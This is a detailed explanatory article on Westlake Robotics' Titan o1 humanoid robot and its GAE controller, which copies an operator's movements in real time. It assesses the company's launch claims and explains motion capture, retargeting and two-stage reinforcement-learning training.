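# Titan o1: how Westlake Robotics' humanoid copies a person's movements in real time

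## What was shown in Hangzhou in March 2026

Titan o1 is a humanoid robot that copies a person's movements as the person makes them. It comes from Westlake Robotics, a company in the eastern Chinese city of Hangzhou with roots in the city's Westlake University. The operator wears motion-capture equipment that records the position and rotation of the body's parts many times a second. A neural network, which the company calls General Action Expert (GAE), turns these measurements into commands for the robot's motors.

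Teleoperation means controlling a machine from a distance, often with a joystick or console. In whole-body teleoperation, the operator controls the robot by moving their own arms, trunk and legs. A person already knows how to crouch or reach under a table, and the robot can use that skill without anyone programming each task. In *TeleGate*, a 2026 conference paper on another system of this kind, Li, Tang and Wu describe the method as critical for humanoids in unstructured surroundings, meaning places not arranged to suit a robot. They say it is difficult because a single controller has to handle very different movements, and that the common remedy, training several specialist controllers and merging them into one, often worsens performance on fast motion.

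Unlike a robot arm on a workbench, a humanoid can fall if it copies a movement badly. During a kick, it stands on one foot, and because its weight and proportions differ from the operator's, a posture that keeps the operator upright can tip the robot over.

### The demonstration

On 13 February 2026, Hangzhou's English-language website, eHangzhou, published a few lines of promotional text titled *Titan o1*. The text advertised an "upgraded GAE model", so an earlier version must have existed. Westlake Robotics announced the robot on 23 March, and the state news agency, Xinhua, reported on it the next day in *Chinese company unveils humanoid robot powered by general action foundation model* (2026).

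An operator in a motion-capture suit waved, turned and kicked a ball, and Titan o1 did the same. Xinhua's reporters found that the two closely matched in arm swing, trunk rotation, step length and kick height. Wang Donglin, the professor who founded the company, told them that the operator was acting spontaneously, that the robot was responding in real time and that it adapts quickly to any operator. In a statement summarised by the news site CnTechPost in *Chinese team releases humanoid robot capable of replicating human movements*, the company described further tests in which the robot squatted, turned and corrected itself after losing its balance.

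The kick is the most informative of the movements shown because the robot has to balance on one leg while the other follows the operator. Neither Xinhua nor CnTechPost gave a figure for the delay, the error in centimetres, or the number of attempts and falls. The demonstration shows that the robot could copy these movements on that occasion, but not how reliably it does so.

The published claims go back to the company and to Wang, so their repetition across several outlets does not independently confirm them. The city website eHangzhou reprinted Xinhua's text as *Chinese company unveils humanoid robot powered by general action foundation model*. TechNode relied on Westlake University, the company's incubator, for the statement that Titan o1 is already a product and no longer a laboratory prototype. In April the data-glove maker MANUS published *How Westlake Robotics' GAE Embodiment AI System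 Achieves Full-Body Teleoperation* (2026), which contains a sentence on GAE's abilities that matches Xinhua's almost word for word. MANUS also has an interest of its own, because it supplied the operator's gloves.

### What the company claimed

Five claims from the launch can be put to some kind of test.

Xinhua and CnTechPost both described the robot as mirroring each move "in milliseconds". The phrase gives almost no information about the actual delay, because it fits both 5 milliseconds and 500. An onlooker would notice a 500-millisecond delay at once, and an operator trying to kick a moving ball would miss it.

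The company also says that the robot can carry out movements it has never performed before. This could mean only that nobody scripted or rehearsed the wave and kick shown that day, which Wang's remark about spontaneous actions supports. It could also make the stronger claim that the controller can handle kinds of movement absent from its training data. The demonstration does not establish the stronger claim, because a wave, a turn and a kick are ordinary movements that any large collection of human motion is likely to contain. A proper test needs motions that the developers deliberately kept out of training.

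According to CnTechPost, one person can control "dozens of devices" at the same time from another location. Xinhua made a more modest claim, that several robots can perform the same tasks together under one operator. Sending one person's movement to many machines in this way is a different achievement from giving each machine its own job.

Westlake Robotics made a fourth claim to Xinhua, that the GAE model can run on a wide range of robots with different structures and sizes. Roboticists call this cross-embodiment (an embodiment is a particular robot body, with its own dimensions, joints and motors). The claim's significance depends on how much extra training each new body requires, and the launch material does not include this information.

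Finally, the development team claimed to be at least six months ahead of similar technology from foreign teams. CnTechPost's *Westlake Robotics secures Pre-A+ funding to advance embodied AI* (2026) reports that the company was still repeating this claim in May. The March statement named no rival or common test, and the claim means little without a comparison with a rival controller on the same motions.

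### The company and the machine

The journalist 钟 (2026) dates the company's founding to June 2021 in *西湖大学系大小脑公司，融了数亿*. The technology outlet 智东西 (2026) puts the start of its business in 2024 in *杭州具身智能通用大脑公司，半年融了5亿元*. Both dates could be right if the company existed for some years before it began trading, but neither article explains the gap. Both describe the company as the first to commercialise Westlake University's own work in AI and robotics. Wang directs the university's Machine Intelligence Laboratory, and the co-founder Zhang Yue is a professor there who specialises in natural language processing. By August 2026, the company had raised 500 million yuan within half a year.

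Westlake Robotics divides its work into a "brain", a "cerebellum" and a robot body. It calls GAE the "cerebellum", after the part of the human brain that coordinates movement and balance. Its "brain" models are separate networks that take camera images and verbal instructions as input. In the March demonstration, the operator took the place of the "brain" by deciding to kick the ball, and GAE only computed how the robot's body could do it.

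The fullest hardware figures are for a robot with a slightly different name, "Westlake o1" (西湖o1), which the company launched early in 2026. According to 智东西, it weighs about 35 kilograms and has 29 joints and a maximum arm load of about 3 kilograms. The body folds for transport, the tools at the ends of the arms can be swapped, and customers can run their own software on an onboard eight-core processor.

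On a robot's specification sheet, "joint" normally means one motor and one degree of freedom, which is one independent way a mechanism can move. A door has one degree of freedom because it can only swing about its hinges. A human hip has three, since the thigh can swing forwards and backwards, swing out to the side, and rotate about its own length. Robot builders usually replace the hip's ball joint with three motors placed close together, each turning about one axis, so a robot's hip is normally counted as three joints.

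The G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, shows how degrees of freedom are counted. Unitree's *人形智能体 AI化身* (宇树科技, 2025) lists three at each hip, one at the knee and two at the ankle, which makes six per leg. Each arm has seven if the buyer takes the optional wrist joints. A later brochure (宇树科技, 2026) gives one range of motion for the knee, 0 to 165 degrees, and three for the waist, one for each axis. Two legs, two arms and the waist come to 12 + 14 + 3 = 29, the same total as for Westlake o1. The G1 also weighs about 35 kilograms. However, the two robots are different machines, and their joints are arranged differently.

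Titan o1 and Westlake o1 are probably the same robot. This is an inference based on one company launching both in the first months of 2026, both running GAE, and both names ending in "o1". Humanoid.Guide's catalogue entry, misspelt *Totan O1*, also suggests this. It lists a weight of 34 kilograms, a height of 134 centimetres and between 29 and 69 degrees of freedom, depending on the configuration. But the catalogue marks the entry "Not Verified", and several of its values are guesses marked "likely" or "estimated". It also rates the robot's strength at 10 kilograms, which is hard to reconcile with an arm load of 3 kilograms. The figures in 智东西 are a better guide to the hardware, and the catalogue's price of 60,000 US dollars needs confirmation from the maker.

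### The technical account of September 2026

Six months after the demonstration, the developers published a description of the controller. In *GAE*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain how they trained it, compare it with a rival and describe some of its limits. Most of what outsiders can know about the system comes from this paper. Eight of the nine authors work at Westlake Robotics, two of them also at Westlake University, and the ninth works only at the university. Wang Donglin is one of the nine. The account is therefore first-hand, and the people who built the system also took the measurements.

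The September paper does not document the March event. The company may well have changed GAE between March and September, as it had evidently done before February. The accuracy scores come from simulation, and most of the trials on real hardware use Unitree's G1. The company's own robot, which the paper calls Westlake O1, appears in fewer of them. Good scores in the paper are therefore evidence of what the method can do, but only indirect evidence about the robot that kicked the ball in March.

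On one point the paper undercuts the company's advertising. In its exhibitor entry for a 2026 trade fair, World Robot Conference's *Westlake Robotics Technology (Hangzhou) Co., Ltd*, the company presents GAE as the world's first general-purpose model of its kind. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, cite several general controllers for humanoid movement from 2025 and use one of them, SONIC, as their point of comparison. GAE may be better than these, but it is hard to see in what sense it came first. (The abbreviation is not unique either: *GAE*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML with the subtitle *Unleashing Physical Potential of VLM with Generalizable Action Expert*, concerns a different system.)

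### From a movement to motor commands

GAE's central component is a policy, a rule for choosing the next action based on the present situation. In GAE, this rule is a trained neural network. Fifty times a second, the network receives the goal, which is a description of the operator's movement, and the robot's proprioception. Proprioception is the robot's sensing of its own body without cameras, including its orientation and the angles and speeds of its joints. The network then outputs one number for each joint, so a robot with 29 joints receives 29 numbers at each step.

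Each number is a target angle. The policy does not drive the motors itself; it passes the targets to simple motor controllers, one for each joint, which engineers call PD controllers, for "proportional" and "derivative". Such a controller computes a torque, or turning force, by a fixed formula:

torque = P × (target angle − actual angle) − D × (speed of the joint)

The first term acts like a spring, pulling the joint towards its target and pulling harder the further away the joint is. The second acts like a damper and keeps the joint from overshooting. Engineers choose the constants P and D. For illustration, if P is 100 newton metres per radian and a motionless joint is 0.1 radian (about 6 degrees) short of its target, the controller commands a torque of 10 newton metres. Unitree lists the G1's maximum joint torque as 120 newton metres.

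Under this formula, a joint that is at rest on its target produces no torque. A bent knee that carries the robot's weight always needs torque, so it can hold still only at some distance from its target. If the policy passed on the operator's knee angle as the target, the robot would sag. The policy therefore has to set a target somewhat straighter than the intended angle, and the difference depends on the load, which changes with every shift of weight. Writing rules for all 29 joints in every possible movement would be impractical, so developers let the network find them by trial and error.

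Wang and colleagues do this with reinforcement learning. They run many simulated robots in parallel in a physics program, where a fall damages nothing. At first the network's outputs are of little use and the robots fail. After every step the program computes a reward, a number that rises as the robot's body comes closer to the desired movement and drops when, for example, a motor is near its limits. A standard learning algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization then adjusts the network slightly to make the actions that led to more reward more probable. The cycle repeats until the robots follow the motions well.

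What the algorithm tries to maximise is a sum over time, in which later rewards count for less:

expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor, which the developers set to 0.97. At 50 steps per second, a reward one second ahead has about 22 per cent of the weight of an immediate one (0.97 to the power of 50). If only the present step counted, the best choice during a kick would be to lift the leg exactly as the operator does, even if the robot toppled half a second later. Because a fall forfeits later rewards, training favours a policy that shifts the robot's weight onto the standing leg in time, without a programmer having to specify this.

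All of this learning takes place before an operator puts on the suit. The company describes Titan o1 as working "without prior programming", which is correct in that nobody scripts the individual movements, but the robot relies on a great deal of prior training. In Hangzhou, its network was applying what it had already learned in simulation to a new stream of input, rather than learning to kick by watching a person kick.

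## From the operator's body to a target the robot can follow

To copy a kick, GAE needs it as a stream of numbers, with a new set every 20 milliseconds. Sensors first map the operator's movement onto a digital skeleton. That skeleton has human proportions and joints, so a second conversion, somewhere between the suit and the motors, has to fit the movement to the robot.

### Recording the movement

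One type of motion-capture suit, the inertial suit, carries small sensor units on the limbs and trunk, each of which measures acceleration, rotation speed and the surrounding magnetic field. *Pedestrian Crowd Management Experiments* (2023) describes one such suit, the Xsens MVN Link, which has 17 units. After calibration and detailed measurement of the wearer, software combines the readings with a jointed skeleton model of the wearer's dimensions and calculates the posture of the whole body. No camera has to see the wearer, so the suit works even in a dense crowd.

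The weakness of inertial capture is drift. The software finds how far a limb has turned by adding up its speed of rotation from moment to moment, so small errors accumulate. A constant error of 0.01 degrees per second would grow to 6 degrees in ten minutes. Gravity provides a fixed reference for correcting tilt but not heading, because its direction is the same whichever way a person faces. According to *Transformer IMU Calibrator* (2025), only the magnetic sensor can correct heading, and nearby metal easily disturbs it. Tilt correction can also fail. In a recording of table tennis, the player's right hand moved so continuously that its sensor couldn't get a steady reading of gravity, and the measured orientation soon drifted.

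Heading errors affect some measurements more than others. *MagShield* (2025) tests a correction for magnetic disturbance and reports that it reduced joint rotation error by 25 per cent and other error measures by about 10 per cent. One reason for the difference is that a limb with the wrong heading often still has its joints in nearly the right places. For example, rotating a vertical shin about its long axis leaves the knee and ankle where they were but turns the foot, so a robot that copied the rotation would set its foot down at the wrong angle.

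Optical capture measures position directly. Cameras around the room follow markers on the body, and the system calculates each marker's position from the directions in which several cameras see it. Researchers often use it to check other methods. *Argus* (2026) notes visible drift in commercial inertial suits. In that study, a volunteer in a Rokoko suit walked in loops indoors and outdoors, returning to the optical capture room about every five minutes so the two methods could be compared. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) points out that optical capture depends on a calibrated workspace for its accuracy, so the operator has to stay inside that space. The cameras also lose a marker when the body hides it, for example when the operator crouches with both arms in front of the chest. Some systems add a few optical markers to an inertial suit to correct its position, but *Pathway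 to Future Symbiotic Creativity* (2022) calls it very difficult to merge the two kinds of data into natural motion.

Virtual-reality (VR) equipment is cheaper than motion capture but measures fewer parts of the body. *TWIST2* (Ze, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) controls a Unitree G1 with a headset, two handheld controllers and two trackers on the operator's lower legs. The set costs about 1,000 dollars and takes about a minute to put on. It measures the head, hands and lower legs, and software estimates everything else. The estimates are least certain at the elbows and knees. For example, a person who rests a hand on a table can still swing the elbow up or down without moving the hand or the shoulder, so one hand position fits many elbow positions. *TWIST2* reports that its elbow and knee tracking was less accurate than that of expensive motion capture.

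Wang and colleagues tried GAE with a similar set, which tracked the operator's head, hands and feet. The VR platform's own software reconstructed a whole-body movement from these points, and the robot followed it smoothly. This demonstration shows that GAE accepts such input, but they give no error figures, so it is unclear how much the missing sensors reduce accuracy. *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) offers a mode that leaves out the leg trackers as well, using only a headset and controllers. A planning program generates the leg movements in this mode, so the operator could not make the robot kick by kicking.

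### One digital body for every source

Each of these devices produces data in its own format. Wang and colleagues convert all their training data, whether from motion capture, video or character animation, into a standard digital body called SMPL (Skinned Multi-Person Linear model). SMPL describes a person with two sets of numbers. The shape parameters, β, describe the build, such as height and limb length, and the pose parameters, θ, describe how each joint is turned. A fixed function computes the body's surface from them, and a fixed matrix J computes the joint positions from the surface:

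surface points = f(β, θ)
joint positions = J × surface points

A recording in this format consists of one β and a series of θ values, one for each moment. Software can therefore transfer the same kick to a taller or shorter body by changing only β.

GAE receives three quantities for each part of the moving SMPL body: its position relative to the body, its linear velocity (speed and direction) and its rotation. Halfway through a kick, the foot might be 40 centimetres in front of the pelvis, moving forwards at 5 metres per second, with the toes pointing up.

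Because the position is relative to the body, GAE does not need the operator's location in the room. That should make it fairly tolerant of an inertial suit's drift in absolute position, although an error in the measured walking speed would still reach the robot. But nothing in this input ties the robot to a particular spot on the floor, so after a long walk it may not end up where the operator's path would have taken it.

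Velocity distinguishes movements that look alike in a still picture. A foot 40 centimetres ahead of the pelvis may be moving towards the ball or back from it. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026), in *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, trained controllers for a simulated G1 with and without the target speeds of the joints. Over 1,024 test motions, the controller without them had a 15 per cent larger error in joint speed and about a 9 per cent larger error in the position of body parts, even though its input included the preceding targets, from which the speeds could have been inferred. Their controllers follow the joints of a converted robot motion, whereas GAE takes human body parts as input, so the percentages do not apply to GAE, but the same ambiguity exists in both.

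### Why a human movement does not fit a robot

*Retargeting Matters* (Araújo, Ze and colleagues, 2025) lists the differences between a person and a humanoid: bone length, range of motion, joint structure, body shape, mass distribution and how the joints are driven. The effect of bone length is easy to calculate.

A robot 1.30 metres tall is about the height of the G1 and close to the unverified catalogue figure for Titan o1. If its operator is 1.75 metres tall, has the same proportions and walks with 70-centimetre steps, every length is multiplied by 1.30 / 1.75 = 0.743, and the robot's matching step is 0.743 × 70 = 52 centimetres.

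Suppose software copies only the joint angles and leaves the rest of the recording unchanged. The operator's legs measure 84 centimetres from hip to ankle, and the robot's measure 62. When the operator takes a 70-centimetre step with straight legs, each leg swings from about 25 degrees in front of the vertical to 25 degrees behind it. The robot's shorter legs swing through the same angles and cover 52 centimetres, the right distance for their length. But the recorded pelvis still moves forwards 70 centimetres with every step, so the robot's standing foot would have to slide forwards 18 centimetres each time to keep up. The recorded pelvis is also too high for the robot. At the widest point of the stride, the operator's hips are 76 centimetres above the ankles, while the robot's legs reach down only 56, so its feet would hang 20 centimetres above the floor.

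An animated figure can slide and float in this way, but gravity and friction prevent a real robot from doing so. Its controller would receive leg angles for a short step and a pelvis speed for a long one. The robot couldn't match both, so it would have to depart from one of them or stumble.

Scaling the pelvis path by the same 0.743 removes both errors, but only if the robot's proportions match the operator's. If the robot's legs measured 58 centimetres instead of 62, its steps would cover 48 centimetres while the pelvis advanced 52, and the foot would still slide 4 centimetres per step. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SMR*, therefore scale the path by the ratio of leg lengths rather than heights.

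The joints also differ. Every joint in SMPL is a ball joint, so a recording can contain a slight twist or sideways bend at the knee. A robot's knee is a hinge that bends in only one plane. The software has to either drop the twist, which leaves the foot pointing the wrong way, or make up for it at the hip or ankle. Even if the robot matches the pose exactly, it can tip over in a crouch that the operator holds easily, because its motors and battery distribute its weight differently.

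### Converting the movement during operation

Most systems deal with these differences by retargeting, which means computing a robot version of the movement and giving that to the controller. In GMR, the method that Araújo and colleagues propose, a developer first pairs the parts of the human skeleton with those of the robot and aligns the two in a rest pose. The software then scales the positions. For an operator of the reference height, the rule is:

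target position = s₁ × (position relative to the pelvis) + s₂ × (position of the pelvis)

The factor s₁ can differ between body parts, so arms and legs can shrink by different amounts, while s₂ applies to the path of the whole body. The next step is inverse kinematics, a search for the joint angles that bring the robot's hands, feet and other parts as close as possible to their targets without exceeding the joints' limits. Each frame's search starts from the previous frame's solution.

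*TWIST* (Ze, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses retargeting in live teleoperation. Optical cameras record the operator 120 times a second, software converts the recording into robot motion 50 times a second, and the controller receives the resulting joint positions and body velocity. Live conversion has to be fast, and it gave less smooth motion than the slow method the team used for its roughly 15,000 training clips. The team therefore improved the live software and added 150 of its own clips to the training data, which contained the flaws of live capture and conversion. This small addition, about half an hour of motion against 42 hours, substantially reduced the controller's errors on new movements.

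Retargeting can itself introduce faults. Araújo and colleagues converted 21 recorded movements for the G1 with three methods, added a fourth version from Unitree, and trained a separate controller on each result. For 14 of the movements, nearly every attempt in simulation succeeded whichever method they used. The failures in the other movements had visible causes. An older method called PHC pushed the robot into the floor in two long dances, by 60 centimetres in one case, and neither controller completed its dance in any of 100 attempts under standard conditions. Another method made the robot's legs pass through each other during a stop-and-go run, and its controller succeeded in 20 of 100 attempts. GMR made the waist angle jump in one dance, and the success rate for that dance in a second simulator was 51 per cent.

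A program can check the target for faults like these before the robot moves, and hold it back if a foot is below the floor, two limbs overlap or a joint has jumped. Being able to check this way is the main advantage of an explicit target. The check takes little computation, but the extra step adds some delay. Some repairs can't be made live. GMR corrects floating and sinking by finding the lowest point in the whole recording and shifting everything by that amount, which is impossible during teleoperation because the operator is still moving.

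A target can also pass every geometric check and still be impossible to carry out, because the checks ignore forces. In a trial by Gu and colleagues, a real G1 became unstable while kneeling with targets from GMR. Their method also produces an explicit target, but it uses a network trained on physics simulations of robots. In simulation, the same controller completed 97 per cent of 400 movements with their targets and 90 per cent with GMR's. So the weakness comes partly from how GMR makes its targets, not from using a separate target.

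### Leaving the conversion to the network

GAE fits human motion to the robot only during training. Wang and colleagues built a second SMPL body with the robot's size and limb proportions and fitted their recordings to it. This body keeps SMPL's ball joints, so the fitting accounts for limb lengths but not for the robot's hinge joints or mass. The generator policy, the first of GAE's two networks, accounts for those by learning to make a simulated robot follow the fitted motion. The executor policy, which runs on the real robot, then takes the original human motion as input but is rewarded for matching the generator's robot motion. In the earlier example, it is given a 70-centimetre human step and learns to produce a robot step of about 52 centimetres.

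This arrangement removes a program that could fail during operation, and the slow work of finding a feasible movement happens beforehand. It may also explain Wang Donglin's remark that the robot adapts quickly to any operator. If the live system maps each operator's pose to the same standard SMPL skeleton as the training data, differences in height largely disappear before the pose reaches the network.

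The drawback is that there is no separate robot motion for a program to check. Software can still limit the joint angles that the network outputs, but these are commands for the next 20 milliseconds and include the offsets that the motors need to carry the robot's weight, so they are a poor guide to where the body is going. When the robot stumbles, its developers also find it harder to tell a bad conversion from a failure of balance. SONIC, the rival controller in GAE's tests, can also take human motion directly as input, but Luo and colleagues trained it with an additional output that reconstructs the robot motion, which developers could in principle inspect.

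Direct input also exposes the network to errors and gaps in the sensor data. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), who also feed human motion straight into the controller in *Beyond Retargeting*, warn that noisy or incomplete input often differs from the training data and can make the robot unstable. Their controller maps unusual input onto the nearest of a learned set of plausible movements. Wang and colleagues rely on a very large and varied collection of motion and add noise during training. This should cover ordinary sensor errors, but if the suit's heading drifts badly, the network could still receive a posture that appears nowhere in the training data.

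It is not known how much GAE gains from reading human motion directly. Wang and colleagues varied the training data and procedure, but they did not compare the finished controller with an otherwise identical one that received retargeted motion.

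## How the controller was trained

GAE's two networks learned by practising a very large number of movements in simulation. Wang and colleagues describe the procedure as it stood in September 2026, and the controller used in the March demonstration may have been trained differently.

### More than 10,000 hours of movement

Wang and colleagues collected motion capture, video and character animation, then added artificial variants, which brought the total to more than 10,000 hours. That is about 1.8 billion frames at GAE's 50 frames per second.

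Public motion-capture archives are far smaller than that. *Movens-Zero* (Bu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists AMASS, the archive that Wang and colleagues cite, at 40 hours and the studio collection LAFAN1 at 4.6. Collections built from web video are much larger, and the same paper lists MotionMillion at more than 2,000 hours and OmniHuMo at 5,048.

Video is plentiful, but movements reconstructed from it are less reliable. Bu and colleagues attribute errors to camera shake, hidden body parts, and uncertainty about scale and the direction of gravity. A reconstructed walker may slide or hover, and the software has to guess the position of a knee behind a table. Their collection holds 15 million sequences of human motion and 5 million robot movements that passed a series of physical checks. They trained a model that generates robot motion, once on fully cleaned data and once on the same number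 of less carefully prepared samples. Cleaning raised the model's tracking score from 0.41 to 0.72. In GAE, the generator policy does much of this cleaning.

### Making new movements from old ones

Wang and colleagues enlarged their collection in three ways. One was mirroring, which swaps left and right, so a kick with the right foot also provides a kick with the left. Mirroring can at most double the data.

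Stitching joins two recordings, so that walking, for example, can lead into running. Software looks for a moment in each recording when the body has a similar posture, and interpolates a short transition between them. Without such examples, the network might train on both gaits but rarely on the change from one to the other. Stitching also prepares the controller for targets specified only as a few key postures, because software interpolates between those postures too.

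Recomposition takes the upper body from one recording and the lower body from another. Combining the arms of someone drinking while standing with the legs of someone walking produces the motion of drinking while walking. The two halves hardly affect each other on a digital skeleton, but on a robot every step shakes the arm and the raised arm shifts the body's balance, so the network has to learn to coordinate them without a recording of the combined motion. Some combinations will make little physical sense. For example, a thrower's arms combined with the legs of someone standing still lack the forward step that braces the throw.

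Recomposition also makes the total number of hours hard to interpret. Suppose a team has 100 one-minute recordings, or 1 hour and 40 minutes of movement. Combining every upper body with every lower body gives 10,000 one-minute movements, or about 167 hours, without any new recording. Wang and colleagues do not say how many hours they had before augmentation, or how much came from each source. Their 10,000 hours of practice material could therefore be based on much less human movement.

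### How much the extra data helps

Wang and colleagues tested whether the data mattered by running an ablation, an experiment that removes or reduces one component and retrains the model. More training data improved tracking overall, and augmentation improved it further. They credit augmentation as a whole rather than mirroring, stitching or recomposition individually.

Hours of recorded motion only indirectly measure how much data such a controller has learned from. In *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots*, Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out that under Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which GAE also uses, the effective training data are rollouts. A rollout is a simulated robot's attempt at a movement, with the rewards it earned. The number of rollouts depends on how many robots the simulator runs at once and for how long. More recordings change what the robots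 attempt, which helps only if the recordings add variety.

Each robot in GAE takes 16 steps between network updates. Wang and colleagues do not give the number of robots, but with 8,192, a common choice, each update would use 131,072 steps, or about 44 minutes of robot time. Attempting every frame of a 10,000-hour collection once would then take nearly 14,000 updates.

In *HoloMotion-1.5*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) assembled 10,103 hours of motion for another large controller, developed at the company Horizon Robotics. In the training stage that used the whole collection, their simulated robots attempted only 448 hours of distinct motion, or 4.4 per cent of the eligible frames. No comparable figure exists for GAE.

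The variety of training data seems to matter more than the amount. According to Wang, Du and colleagues, experiments by Zeng and colleagues showed that tripling the data from a single collection brought marginal gains, while adding complementary collections improved tracking across sources. In *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026) discarded most of their data, removing repetitive, infeasible and low-quality clips from AMASS and LAFAN1 until about 3.5 hours remained. In their tests, the resulting controller completed 98.3 per cent of motion-capture movements and 94.6 per cent of movements from video. The team credits the small collection's sufficiency to a network component that gives less weight to parts of the target that do not fit the robot's current motion.

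The benefit of more data also depends on the network. *Humanoid-GPT* (2026) compared controllers in simulation. When the training data grew from 200 million to 2 billion tokens (units of motion data), one conventional network improved little, while a Transformer, the type of network GAE uses, continued to improve.

GAE's ablation is consistent with this, since stitching and recomposition add new transitions and combinations, while plain copying would add repeats. The ablation supports using a large and varied collection, but it does not show that a controller of this quality needs 10,000 hours.

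### The generator: finding a movement the robot can make

The generator policy learns to follow the human movements after they have been fitted to the robot's proportions. It trains under easy conditions, with no pushes to the robot and the same physics in every attempt.

The generator also receives privileged information, meaning exact values that a simulator can supply but a real robot's sensors cannot. These include the position and speed of every body part and the forces at its points of contact. The generator's input includes the last 100 frames (two seconds) of the robot's state and the target movement. It also includes the next 32 frames (0.64 seconds) of the target, so an upcoming kick is in the input before the foot leaves the ground.

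Training in simulation teaches the generator to correct errors in its target movements. For example, a reconstruction from video might show a walker whose standing foot hovers 5 centimetres above the floor and trembles. In the simulation, gravity brings the robot's foot down to the floor. Trembling lowers the reward because the developers penalise abrupt changes in the motor commands. The movement that earns the most reward is therefore close to the recording but consistent with gravity, friction and the limits of the motors.

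Once the generator is trained, Wang and colleagues run it on their collection and record what the robot does: the position, speed and rotation of its body parts and the angles and speeds of its joints. These rollouts are the targets for the second network. Wang and colleagues do not say what happens to movements the generator fails at. If they kept those rollouts, the second network would have been trained on some stumbles, and if they dropped them, the hardest movements would be missing from its training.

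### The executor: making the same movement under worse conditions

The executor policy can use only information available on a real robot: the direction of gravity relative to the body, the body's rotation speed, the angles and speeds of the joints, and its own previous command. It receives no contact forces or direct measurement of how fast the robot is travelling.

A history of 100 frames partly makes up for the missing values. If a leg repeatedly lags behind its commands, for instance, the robot is probably carrying extra weight. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman found that without any history, their own controller's errors in the position and orientation of the robot's base rose by 38 to 50 per cent, and errors in its other body parts by 10 to 11 per cent. Doubling the history from 10 steps to 20 did not consistently improve the results, so it is unclear how much GAE gains from using 100 frames.

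The executor also receives the original human movement. It does not receive future frames, because they do not exist during live operation, and it learns to allow for delay. Because its reward depends on the generator's rollout, each training example in effect pairs a flawed human recording with a clean robot movement. This should teach the executor to ignore common flaws in its input, such as a trembling foot, because following them earns no reward.

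All of this happens under domain randomization. The simulator varies the robot's physical properties, its motors, the delay of its commands and the disturbances from outside, so that the real robot becomes one more variation among many. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report*, give a typical set of ranges for the predecessor of HoloMotion-1.5:

| What varies | Range |
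|---|---|
| Static friction coefficient | 0.3 to 1.6 |
| Mass of pelvis or torso | 1 kg lighter to 2 kg heavier |
| Strength of the joint controllers (P and D) | 90 to 110 per cent |
| Delay of commands | 0 to 2 control steps |
| Height of bumps in the floor | up to 4 cm |
| Sudden pushes | every 1 to 3 seconds, changing horizontal speed by up to 0.5 m/s in each direction |

The friction range alone changes the task. A 35-kilogram robot presses on the floor with about 343 newtons. Its feet start to slip at a sideways force of 103 newtons when the friction coefficient is 0.3, and at 549 newtons when it is 1.6. A quick turn that is safe on the high-friction floor would make the robot fall on the low-friction one.

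Wang and colleagues gradually increase the strength and variety of these disturbances. The executor first learns to follow movements, then to follow them on slippery floors and after pushes. The researchers do not describe the schedule for these increases.

### Why two stages can work better than one

Training a policy in a single stage would expose it to flawed targets and changing physics at the same time. When a robot falls, the cause may be a bad command from the policy, a target that no robot could follow, or an unusually slippery floor, but the learning algorithm receives only the low reward. If the target was impossible, the algorithm still makes the policy's commands less probable, even though they may have been as good as any. These errors partly cancel over many attempts, but learning becomes slow and unstable.

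Training the generator and executor separately makes it easier to tell what caused a low reward. The physics never changes while the generator trains, so a low reward points to the commands or the target. The executor trains on targets that a simulated robot has already performed, so a low reward points to the commands or the disturbance. The cause can still be unclear, since a movement that succeeded under normal friction may be impossible when the friction coefficient is 0.3.

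Wang and colleagues compared this two-stage controller with a policy trained from scratch, using three test sets of about 50 movements each that they had kept out of training. The two-stage controller succeeded more often on all three. Its advantage was smallest for walking and waving, larger for running, kicking and squatting, and largest for jumping, crawling and standing up.

The pattern fits their explanation, because flawed targets and disturbances should do the most harm in fast movements, but it does not prove that the explanation is right. The two-stage controller also benefited from the privileged information that went into the generator and from the training time of a second network. Wang and colleagues do not say whether the policy trained from scratch got as much training in total.

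Amadio and Mingo Hoffman found much less benefit in a related method, teacher–student training, in which a network with privileged information guides one without it. Most errors fell by 3 to 8 per cent, one stayed the same, and the error in the orientation of the robot's base rose by 8 per cent. They judged these gains small relative to the added complexity. However, two-stage training had less opportunity to help in their experiment, because they had filtered their recordings beforehand. Every controller also completed all 1,024 test movements without a fall, so no method could have improved the success rate. Ma and colleagues also trained in one stage, on carefully selected data. Two stages may therefore be most useful to a team that wants to include large amounts of imperfect video.

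GAE also differs in what the first network passes to the second. In teacher–student training, the student is usually trained to match the teacher's commands. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) do this with several teachers in *From Experts to a Generalist*. They sort movements into six groups, such as jumping and slow walking, train a specialist for each, and then train one general network to reproduce the specialists' commands. GAE's executor never receives the generator's commands and is rewarded only for the resulting movement. This helps on a slippery floor, where the commands that worked under normal friction would make the robot slip, because the executor can learn others that bring the body into the same position.

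### What earns a reward

At every step the program scores four aspects of the robot's movement: the position of its body parts, their speed, their speed of rotation and their orientation. Each score lies between 0 and 1 and counts equally. The formula for position is:

position reward = exp(−k × weighted average distance between body parts and their targets)

The program measures positions relative to the pelvis, and the average covers the pelvis, torso, hips, knees, ankles, shoulders, elbows and wrists. The constant k sets how strict the score is. Wang and colleagues do not give its value, but if k were 5 per metre, for example, an average error of 4.5 centimetres would score exp(−0.225) = 0.80, and an error of 20 centimetres would score exp(−1) = 0.37.

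The same formula makes small errors worth correcting. Reducing the error from 5 centimetres to zero raises the score by 0.22, while reducing it from 50 to 45 raises it by only 0.02. Chen and colleagues square the distance in their formula, so their score changes less when the error is near zero. An error of 4.5 centimetres in every body part still earns 0.98 on their main position score. They also use a stricter score for the torso, wrists and ankles.

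With an exponential score, a robot far from its target gains almost nothing by moving a little closer, so developers commonly end an attempt before the robot gets that far away. Chen and colleagues, for example, end it once the pelvis is more than 25 centimetres from its target. Wang and colleagues do not state their rule for ending an attempt.

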